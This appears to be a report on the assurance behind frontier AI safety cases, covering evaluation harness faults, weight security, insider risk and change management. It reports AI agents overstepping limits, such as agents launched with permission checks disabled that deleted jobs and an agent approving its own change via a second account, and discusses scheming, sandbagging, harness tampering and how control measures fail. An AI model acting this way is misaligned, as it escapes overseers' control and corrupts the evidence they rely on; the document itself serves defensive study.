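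It is easy to overestimate how independent two sets of tests are. Two teams may write separate harnesses but send their requests to the same serving software. If there is a 5% chance that a fault in that software makes every test look like a pass, passing results can raise the odds that the system is safe by a factor of at most 20, no matter how many harnesses the teams build.

A check that takes less work is to run a model that evaluators already know can solve more than ten exercises. A harness that always reports a pass would pass this model too. If the harness correctly records a high score, evaluators can rule out that fault, and in the illustration a pass is worth 47.5 again. Other faults could remain. For example, a harness that cuts off long answers might score the known model correctly but give too low a score to a new model that writes more.

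### Grading tools by how much people rely on them

Engineers in aviation and carmaking grade each tool by the consequences of a malfunction and collect more evidence for tools whose malfunction would be more serious. This process is called tool qualification.

Under the aviation standard DO-178C and its companion DO-330, a tool needs qualification if engineers use it to replace or reduce a required step and do not check its output. The strictest of the five qualification levels is for tools that produce part of the most critical flight software, because they could insert an error into it. A testing tool can only miss an error, so it usually gets the lowest level. It moves up one level if engineers also use its results to justify skipping other checks on the most critical software.

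The automotive standard ISO 26262 puts a tool in the strictest of three classes if a malfunction could make it introduce an error or fail to detect one, and nobody would be likely to notice. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, also requires basic control over tools. A checklist for assessors from the 61508 Association (2023) includes evidence that all tools used to create or test the software are under configuration management, meaning that the company tracks their versions and changes. This applies at every safety level.

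The same approach could help AI developers decide where to concentrate their effort. The harness behind an inability argument needs a great deal of scrutiny because its faults are easy to miss. A language model that grades open-ended answers also needs close checking unless people re-mark a good sample of its work. A program that draws charts needs little scrutiny if an analyst recalculates the figures.

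Aviation can be lenient with testing tools because an aircraft's safety also rests on design reviews, analysis and other tests. An AI safety case that relies mostly on test scores has less other evidence to support it, so its harness should meet a higher standard than an ordinary testing tool. Engineers normally qualify a particular version of a tool for a particular use, but an AI developer may edit its harness every week, so the developer would need checks that run automatically after each change.

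### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness, which is the ability to know about its own circumstances and use that knowledge. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness to show that the model fell short.

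A team of six from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the non-profit SaferAI and City St George's, University of London, examined this case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. Each gave about a day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work altogether. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then mapped ways the model could cause severe harm, looked for defeaters at every step of the argument and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

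The reviewers weighed each result by considering whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but they graded it in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate confirmation that the model lacked strong stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. Their judgements on situational awareness were also moderate for the behaviours tested and weak for the broader ability.

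Overlap between tests was one reason for these low grades. In nine of the eleven situational awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests provided meaningful support.

In one counter-case, reviewers argue that testing the product cannot justify deployment on its own. Developers keep updating a model between major releases, so without configuration management, a good result for one version may not hold for the next. The reviewers point to Knight Capital and CrowdStrike, where faulty software updates caused heavy losses. They also argue that without independent checks on the evaluation infrastructure, a low score could reflect a flaw in the test or interference by a model working inside the company. They add that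 test scores do not show whether the organisation will keep up its oversight or whether its safety staff are competent.

The reviewers showed that the published argument leaves out claims that its conclusion needs, not that DeepMind's infrastructure was faulty. They worked mainly from published documents and had little contact with the company, which clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. DeepMind may have had strong controls that it did not describe. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as research, in which case it would have had less reason to document such controls.

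The reviewers also praised much of the case. It makes a clear claim about inability, which avoids the harder task of proving that the model has good intentions. DeepMind made the tests public, laid out the argument clearly and listed many of its own defeaters. The reviewers considered the case more explicit than most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and they attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

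### When the model can reach the infrastructure

In the illustration, a broken harness was equally likely whether the model was safe or dangerous. That assumption is reasonable for an accidental bug, but not if the model can alter the harness. Suppose the chance of a broken harness is 10% with a safe model and 30% with a dangerous one that might interfere. A pass then favours safety by only about 3 to 1. If an investigation finds that the model tampered with the harness, the finding is also a rebutting defeater, because it is direct evidence of dangerous behaviour.

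Barrett and colleagues conclude that attacks on the assurance infrastructure can themselves lead to harm. An agent working inside a company could distort the safety case, influence its reviewers, overwhelm them with complexity or create pressure to approve. It could also damage the evidence through ordinary mistakes. People may then remove safeguards or grant the agent more access based on a case that it helped to corrupt.

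Their draft safety case for the robotics company therefore includes three claims about the agent's part in producing evidence:

- Anything the agent writes, including tests and descriptions of its own changes, counts as evidence only if someone confirms it independently.
- The agent did not write or modify the tools that check its work. The supporting evidence would be a record for each tool of who wrote it and how others reviewed it.
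- The agent has no access to the safety case, the review or the decision, and the company enforces and monitors this restriction.

A company might use several checking tools so that one catches what another misses. If the agent helped write all of them, they may have the same blind spots and together catch no more than one tool would.

This work is an argument about what could happen and does not record any actual attacks. A small team played the safety experts and managers of a fictional company, and the evidence for all three claims is still "to be gathered". According to the draft, the ban on access is so far only a policy, so staff might break it without anyone noticing. Barrett and Bloomfield also worked on the DeepMind review, so the two papers' agreement about evaluation infrastructure is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

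### Deliberate underperformance

One objection to focusing on infrastructure is that a capable model could deliberately underperform on the test. The illustration supports this objection. If a dangerous model recognises the test and underperforms often enough to pass half the time, a pass on a flawless harness favours safety by only 1.9 to 1. A 10% chance of a broken harness lowers this to 1.7 to 1, so repairing the harness would gain almost nothing.

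DeepMind's list of defeaters includes sandbagging and awareness of being tested. The reviewers object that the case nevertheless treats the results as reliable and uses no technique to rule out sandbagging. They also see a circularity, because a model with some situational awareness would have the means and a reason to do badly on tests for it. A low score is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do. They add that safety engineers usually want the probability of a severe failure to be around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this through outside testing alone.

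Sound infrastructure is necessary for behavioural evidence, though the objection is right that it is not sufficient. Where sandbagging is likely, sandbagging may be the larger problem. Even so, an inability argument can ignore only those faults that could not have lowered the score. Attempts to detect sandbagging also depend on the infrastructure. An evaluator might compare the model's scores under different prompts, or read transcripts for signs that it recognised the test. Neither method is informative if the harness ran the wrong model or lost some of the transcripts.

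A developer could also stop relying on inability and argue that its controls would catch a dangerous model. Barrett and colleagues take this route because they expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable systems. They class test awareness as a serious defeater for the inability branch of their case that does not apply to the control branches. In the control branches, the company inspects the code that the agent writes, so a misleadingly low test score does not weaken the argument. The company measures how well the inspection works by planting harmful changes and counting how many the inspection catches. This avoids the sandbagging problem only if the agent under assessment does not write the planted changes, since it could make them easy to find.

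Relying on controls makes the infrastructure more important, because it has to prevent harm as well as produce evidence. In the robotics company's case, software blocks any change that does not match an approved request, checking tools run where the agent cannot edit them, and staff can suspend the agent and trace everything it contributed. An agent that could change its own permissions or rewrite the records used to trace its work could defeat all three controls.

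## Control over who can copy, change or run the model weights

A developer's filters, monitors and off switches work only on the servers where the developer has installed them. They have no effect on a copy of the model that runs somewhere else. Most safety cases therefore depend on three properties of the weights:

- Confidentiality: nobody has a copy without the developer's permission.
- Integrity: nobody has replaced or altered the weights without permission.
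- Control of use: the model runs only on systems, and for people, that the developer has approved.

Keeping the weights confidential supports claims about safeguards, such as a filter on a hosted service that stops users from getting help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards". Theft can also go unnoticed. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder can copy the weights without altering the original file, so a later check of the file's hash would find nothing wrong.

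Integrity supports test results, which apply to the model in use only if nobody changed the weights after the test.

Controlling who can run the model supports claims about monitoring, such as "we would notice if someone used the model to plan an attack". This control can fail even if the weights stay secret and intact. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key for sending requests to its models, though nobody took any weights. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the contractors used models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology requests.

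When a model is stolen, the developer loses control over how it is used, as well as its confidentiality. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) therefore separates theft from sabotage and misuse inside the company.

How much each property matters depends on the argument. If a model can't help with a cyberattack even without safeguards, a thief gains little from stealing it unless they can improve it with more training or better tools. An inability argument therefore depends mainly on integrity. An argument that safeguards or monitoring would prevent harm depends on all three.

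### What an attacker could change

*AI Integrity* describes several ways to change a model's behaviour without permission. An attacker could replace the weights with a version trained elsewhere. Crude damage, such as random changes to the weights, is easy to detect because the model suddenly performs worse than the developer recorded for earlier saved versions. A carefully trained replacement might match the original on ordinary tests and behave differently only in certain situations. Comparing the file's hash with a signed hash of the original would reveal either change.

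An attacker could instead alter the standing prompt that the serving software adds to each request. The weights would still match their approved hash, so the developer has to check the prompt separately.

Changes to the training specification are harder to detect. The specification includes the data, the filters that remove bad data, and the rules for rewarding the model. Someone who adds harmful examples or substitutes a weaker filter changes what the model learns. The developer may then sign the resulting weights as genuine, and every later hash check will pass. Data for the later stages of training comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. *AI Integrity* recommends that more than one person approve each change to a dataset and that developers record every filter and modification they apply.

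Training can also depart from its specification by accident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that configuration errors caused some runs to train on the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns rewards, for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, which an assessor could compare with a run's settings.

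### Seven controls and the records they leave

An assessor needs records of what people did as well as the written policy, as in a financial audit. Public descriptions give limited detail. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten controls over weights and describes each in a sentence or two. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the next edition also lists ten, but that Anthropic redacted caveats on six without identifying which.

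Least privilege means each account has only the permissions its work requires. The history of Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 plan to replace permanent high-level access to weights with temporary access, and to give researchers tools that work without direct access. An assessor would ask for a list of every account that can read or change the weights, with the reason for each permission and the date it expires. The list should come straight from the storage system and include the accounts that programs use.

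Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before anyone can access the weights. The assessor would ask for the approval log and a separate log of actual access, then pick entries from the access log and look for the matching approvals. Starting from the approvals would miss any access that bypassed the process.

Separation of duties splits a risky task between people. For example, the engineer who trains a model should not be able to put it into service alone, and the evaluator who tests it should not be able to edit its weights. For recent releases, an assessor would ask who trained, tested, approved and installed each model. The assessor would also ask who can change permissions, because an administrator who can take on both roles could get around the separation.

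Developers can keep the keys that encrypt or sign model weights in specialised hardware, which uses a key on request but never releases it. An intruder can copy a key that is stored in an ordinary file. Anthropic also requires hardware keys for logging in, so that a fake login page is less likely to capture an employee's credentials. The relevant records are an inventory of keys, a list of who can use each one, and the devices' usage logs. Encryption doesn't protect weights that a server has already decrypted to run the model, so the assessor also needs to know who can reach those servers.

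Limiting how fast data can leave the network slows theft of the weights. A large model's weights can be several terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, which gives security staff more time to notice the transfer. An assessor would ask for the network rules, any exceptions, traffic totals and the response to past alerts. Staff could also send out a harmless file of the same size to see how soon someone stops them.

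Servers can check the signature on a weight file whenever they load it, refuse to run a file that fails, and log each result with the file's hash. But a broken check that accepts every file would also produce a log full of successes, so the assessor should ask to see the server reject a deliberately altered file.

Periodic access reviews remove permissions that people no longer need. An assessor would ask for dated reviews, the decision on each account, and evidence that staff closed the accounts they meant to close. If a manager approved 600 accounts in ten minutes, the review is weak evidence.

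### Security levels and developers' stated standards

Developers often describe their security by the attackers it should stop. The best-known scale comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 ways to attack weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could use each one, and defines five security levels. The talk *Security* explains that level 1 protects against amateurs, level 3 against cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the developer a priority target. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* proposed a first set of requirements for level 5.

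Anthropic uses its own scale. In February 2026, it said that its ASL-3 protections, which cover its most capable models, aim to protect weights against most attackers. It excluded three groups:

- state programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources
- sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as insiders with persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them.

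Despite the word "sophisticated", this definition depends on access, not skill. Before May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods, and says that no frontier developer currently meets the higher bar.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes securing weights against theft and unauthorised changes a condition for accepting the risk of a model with dangerous capabilities. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains that the new standard for misuse risks, "Security Level 2+", adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the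 previous version reserved level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams.

Google DeepMind can accept a model whose security falls short of the recommended level if it judges that security adequate for other reasons, such as matching what others apply to similar models. Citing the framework therefore doesn't establish that a model meets the recommended level, so a safety case needs to state the security actually in place.

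OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, even if the company has no plans to deploy it. OpenAI has since reported that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. At that threshold, a safety case would need evidence about who can access an unreleased model. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a governance framework that explains how its security practices align with Californian and EU rules.

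*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, estimates that leading companies are at roughly RAND level 3, which is not designed to stop states. Anthropic's policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by another outsider, argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud services offer Anthropic's models. Anthropic maintains that its programme does protect against corporate espionage. Because of such disputes, a safety case should say whether its security claims cover attacks by employees of the developer's cloud providers.

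*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. The paper found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. It also warns that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure their own risk against their competitors'. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's actual security may be better or worse than its score suggests.

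### How an exclusion becomes an unstated premise

Suppose a developer argues that its filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, that everyone who uses the model goes through the filter, and that users therefore can't get such help. The second step assumes that nobody is running a stolen copy. To support it, the developer cites a security programme that stops most attackers but doesn't cover insiders with access to the weights. The argument therefore also has to assume that no such insider will take a copy. If only a security appendix mentions that insiders aren't covered, a reader of the main argument may miss this assumption.

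The missing premise can decide whether the case succeeds. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event to one in ten million. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an excluded attacker steals the weights, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a theft leads to such an event. Together they give a yearly probability of one in a million from theft alone, which is ten times the limit, so the case would fail even if the filter were perfect.

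A safety case can still reasonably exclude some attackers. A company may not have the resources to stop a determined state, and a state that stole a model might guard it closely. The developer should then state the exclusion as a premise of the argument and support it, for instance with evidence about staff vetting or an estimate of the harm a theft would cause. It could also limit the conclusion to periods when no excluded attacker has the weights, but decision-makers would then have to judge the remaining risk themselves.

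An insider with access to the systems that process model weights may be able to alter the weights, and could hide the effect of the change if they can also edit the evaluation logs. An assessor therefore needs to compare the list of people who can access the weights with the list of people who can change the evidence.

### Insiders and AI agents with privileges

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* argues that internal models make insiders more dangerous because the models are both powerful tools for causing damage and valuable targets for theft or sabotage. *AI Integrity* considers insider attacks moderately likely and pays particular attention to executives, who can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Two-person approval gives little protection if the second person works for the first and cannot refuse.

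AI agents are another kind of insider, because an agent that runs code for a researcher needs credentials and often works with the researcher's own permissions. The February 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.6 very occasionally used credentials in ways the user had not intended.

The commentary on the August report describes a more serious case. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have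 stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

An assessor should therefore ask for the same records about agents as about employees. This is easier if each agent has its own account, so that the logs distinguish its actions from those of the person it works for. An agent's access should expire when its task ends, and any agents it starts should have no more permissions than it has. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an agent that, while UK AISI was testing it on the live internet, used a second account it controlled to approve its own change to an outside software project. A developer that lets agents approve requests could face the same problem. Two copies of a model may make the same mistake or share the same aim even if they have separate accounts, so at least one approval for access to weights should come from a person.

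Monitoring of agents is still incomplete. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical development work. AI would search these records for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The roadmap also mentions the possibility of AI models manipulating the training of other models. If an agent helps to search the records, the developer has to prevent it from editing them.

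### What tight access costs

*AI Integrity* acknowledges that many security measures slow down work enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Suppose 200 researchers each request access to weights twice a week and wait 20 minutes each time. The delays would total about 133 hours a week, or the working time of more than three people. If better tools let all but 20 of them work without direct access, the delays would fall to about 13 hours. Once someone has built the tools, removing the need for access can therefore delay researchers less than controlling it.

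Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in April 2026, as its own use of agents outgrew older access controls. It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. The work reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. In May, the company doubted that it could completely isolate its networks within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how isolation affects productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

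Tight limits on access can also hinder safety research. Researchers need a model's weights to examine its internals, and *AI Integrity* notes that such examination can often find hidden behaviour that outside testing misses. Splitting knowledge of a system between teams limits what one insider can do, but it reduces productivity and concentrates power among the few people who understand the whole system.

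A developer can use the safety case to decide which security measures are worth the burden. Signing weight files and checking the signatures on loading should interfere little with research, and almost every argument based on test results depends on this protection. Full isolation is much more burdensome. It is easiest to justify when a model would be dangerous without its safeguards, because the safety case then depends on nobody stealing the weights.

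### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and then can't control who runs the model or how. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that open models are very hard to monitor or fit with safeguards, and that developers can't withdraw them after release. He argued against banning open models but supported mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

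When a developer releases a model's weights for download, users can check that their copy is genuine by comparing its hash with the one the developer published. But anyone with a copy can alter it, so a test of the original doesn't establish how altered versions will behave.

The developer of an open model therefore can't base a safety case on a filter it runs, on monitoring or on closing the accounts of people who misuse the model. It can still argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but the tests have to account for further training and better tools. In the cyber example, a score of 3 out of 40 would not support that argument if a few days of extra training raised it to 15. The developer could also argue that the release adds little risk because similar models are already available. Google DeepMind's framework also allows the argument that the benefits of open release outweigh the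 risks.

Open release also makes some evidence easier to check, because outside researchers can run the tests on the same weights with their own harness, without relying on the developer's servers or logs. But if they find a dangerous ability, the developer can't take the model back. If the model were hosted, the developer could restrict access or shut it down while investigating.

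## Showing that the model tested is the model in use

A matching hash shows that a server has the same weights the evaluators tested, but not that it uses them in the same way. Someone who requests a hosted model by name gets whatever weights, instructions, filters and software the provider is running at the time, and providers often change these without changing the name. In April 2025, an OpenAI training update made GPT-4o unusually eager to agree with users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) points out that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

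A safety claim is "bound" if the name it uses for a system refers to the same configuration wherever and whenever people mean to rely on the claim. A claim can be bound for one region or one week and unbound beyond that. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but a later reader can't tell whether they are dealing with that system.

OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to its responses, which is the most detailed identifier any provider offers. Ristea and Mavroudis analysed 69,600 observations of this code across six model names over two months. None of the names reliably identified a single configuration, including dated versions that are supposed to stay the same. An evaluator therefore needs a fuller record than the provider's label.

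### What to record

| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every file, including any add-on trained for a particular use |
| Numerical format | How many digits the server keeps when it stores and multiplies numbers |
| Prompts | The full text of the system prompt and anything else that software adds to a request |
| Tools and documents | Each tool's version and permissions, and a hash of any document collection the model searches |
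| Filters | Their versions, their blocking thresholds and the requests they cover |
| Run settings | Randomness, reasoning effort, and limits on answer length and number of steps |
| Conversation history | How much of the earlier exchange the model still sees |
| Serving software and hardware | Versions of the software and compiler, and the type of chip |
| Routing | The rules that send requests to particular servers or experimental variants |

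Software should export this record from the running system at the start and end of a test, because an engineer's description may be out of date. The developer can export the same record from the deployed system and compare the two. The safety case has to account for each difference, such as a filter that evaluators switched off to test for inability.

Published safety cases can be vague even about which components they cover. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

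### Identical weights, different behaviour

Suppose engineers run the model that solved 3 of 40 cyber exercises on a second server, keeping the same weights but changing one other item.

Developers might edit a model's system prompt. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code, to write at most 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, at most 100 in a final answer. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a 3% drop in scores on one evaluation. In a test for dangerous abilities, a drop like this would make the model look safer than it is without the instruction.

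Developers might adjust a filter that rates each request from 0 to 1 for danger and blocks anything above 0.5. If an engineer raises the threshold to 0.8 after complaints from security students, a request rated 0.7, which the filter used to block, now reaches the model.

Or they might choose a coarser numerical format, which saves memory. A model gives every possible next word a score and, with randomness turned off, picks the highest. Suppose each score is the sum of two stored numbers. "Connect" scores 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28 and "stop" scores 0.16 + 0.10 = 0.26, so the model writes "connect". If the server rounds every number to one decimal place, "connect" scores 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, "stop" scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and the model writes "stop". Real models add far more terms, and most of the rounding errors cancel out. But an agent that issues one different command early in an exercise may get a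 different result. If the server rounds the numbers after loading them, the file's hash still matches.

### How a controlled change works

Change management is meant to stop anyone from altering these items without others knowing. An engineer who wanted to add the word limit would go through these steps:

1. Request. The engineer describes the change, the reason for it and the items in the configuration record that it affects.
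2. Risk rating. Someone responsible for the safety case checks which claims depend on those items and decides how much testing the change needs.
3. Tests. The team compares the new configuration with the one in the safety case.
4. Approval. A person other than the author reads the change and the results. The release system refuses any change without this approval.
5. Release. The change goes to a small share of traffic first, and the system saves a new configuration record.
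6. Rollback. The team keeps the previous configuration ready and decides in advance which results would make it switch back.
7. Emergency change. If waiting would be dangerous, two people can release a fix before the tests are complete. The fix expires after, say, 48 hours unless it passes the normal process.

The approval step failed at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change violated its policies and that someone had circumvented its prompt review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review,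 and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for a similar episode in February. An auditor would probably call the May failure a design flaw, since the system accepted an unreviewed change. xAI also began publishing Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders comment on them but does not prove that the published text is the one running.

Tests and reviews can also miss a harmful change. Anthropic tested its word limit for several weeks and found no decline. The 3% drop appeared only when it later ran a broader set of evaluations. Another change, on 26 March, was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour's break, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic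 took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments, one of them internal, made the bug hard to reproduce. More staff will now use exactly the version that customers get. Anthropic also decided to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to release changes gradually if they might reduce the model's ability.

A failure outside AI shows how much a bad release can cost. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and that no second technician had checked the work. While trying to stop the losses, staff removed the new code from the seven correct servers, which made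 the problem worse. A team therefore needs to rehearse a rollback as well as plan one.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The update changed configuration content, which can be as dangerous as program code, so prompts and filter thresholds need the same controls as code. In both incidents, one accepted change caused severe harm without any deception, and the DeepMind reviewers cite them against the assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause such harm.

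### Changes that nobody requested

Some faults never go through change management because nobody intends to change the model's behaviour. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of its models' answers worse. The first affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). InfoQ (2025) describes it as a routing error that affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second, a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips, corrupted the output of three models for between a few days and just over a week. The third, a hidden bug in a compiler (the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips), affected a fourth model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

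Bugs like these do not change the weights, so a hash check would miss them, but they could still spoil a test. During the worst hour, a test that takes 20 requests would have had a 97% chance of sending at least one to the wrong servers if the software had routed each request independently. Anthropic later acknowledged that its evaluations did not capture the decline and that privacy controls slowed the investigation (quoted in Willison, 2025). Reports from users helped isolate the bugs. A developer could look for such faults by continuously running a fixed set of questions on every type of hardware and comparing the answers.

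A training error can weaken evidence collected much later, for instance by teaching a model to hide its reasoning from evaluators. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a few science and maths tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

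Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In one set of tests, the model tried to complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote out long reasoning, up from roughly zero for earlier models, though Anthropic doesn't attribute the rise to the error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises how long the error went unnoticed. A hash would correctly identify the weights this training produced but would not reveal the error, so the configuration record should also link to the training run's settings.

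### Reporting the score of a different version

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". The Decoder (2025) reported that this version wrote longer answers with many emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to optimise for human preference. LMArena added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened its policies.

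*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good. For example, if chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points, the best of 27 equal variants will score about 20 points too high on average. A developer making an inability argument could do the opposite, testing many versions and reporting the lowest score. A reviewer could see this selection if the developer saved a configuration record before each test and reported every test.

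### Which changes void a safety claim

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A safety case can do the same for each claim. The right response to a change depends on whether it could make the claim false without contradicting any of the existing evidence:

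| Change | Claim that the model lacks an ability | Claim that filters prevent misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the weights | Void | Void |
| New tools, or more steps allowed per task | Void | Retest requests that involve them |
| Edited system prompt | Partial retest | Partial retest |
| New numerical format, chip or serving software | Partial retest | Partial retest |
| Higher blocking threshold on a filter | Stands | Void |
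| New layout for the chat window | Stands | Stands |

The higher filter threshold does not affect the inability claim, which evaluators test without filters. But it invalidates the claim about misuse, because requests that the filter used to block now reach the model.

The engineer who wants the change should not decide which row it belongs in, because a low rating means less work. The person responsible for the safety case can decide on partial retests. If a claim becomes void, the board or regulator that accepted the case should decide whether the system can stay in service. Until someone collects new evidence, the developer has to restore the old configuration, restrict the system or rely on a different argument.

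A partial retest can easily be too small. Suppose the model's true success rate on the cyber exercises was 7.5%, or 3 in 40, and a change raises it to 25%, which matches the threshold of ten of the forty exercises. The team reruns ten exercises and investigates if the model solves two or more. If all exercises are equally hard and independent, the team will miss the change 24% of the time, and it will investigate 17% of changes that have no effect. Rerunning all forty and investigating at seven or more successes cuts these rates to about 10% and 3%.

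### Tying safety claims to particular files

With hundreds of files and frequent changes, people will struggle to keep track of which claims remain valid. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software for this, called the Composable Assurance Framework. Its basic unit is a machine-readable safety assertion with six parts:

- the property, such as resistance to a type of attack
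- a description in ordinary language
- the metric
- the value measured
- the evidence, which includes a hash of the file tested and a link to the logs
- the context, such as the dataset and software version.

If someone changes the file, its hash no longer matches and the assertion doesn't apply to the new version.

Three kinds of rule connect the assertions. A propagation rule determines how an assertion changes when someone transforms a file. In Zhao's example, a chatbot looks up answers in 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. The developer adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the software calculates the new accuracy as (0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 0.92. An aggregation rule combines assertions about separate components. A dependency rule makes one assertion conditional on another. For instance, a test score might count only if the training run finished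 properly. When a file changes, the software rechecks only the assertions that depend on it, and it blocks a release that breaks the safety policy.

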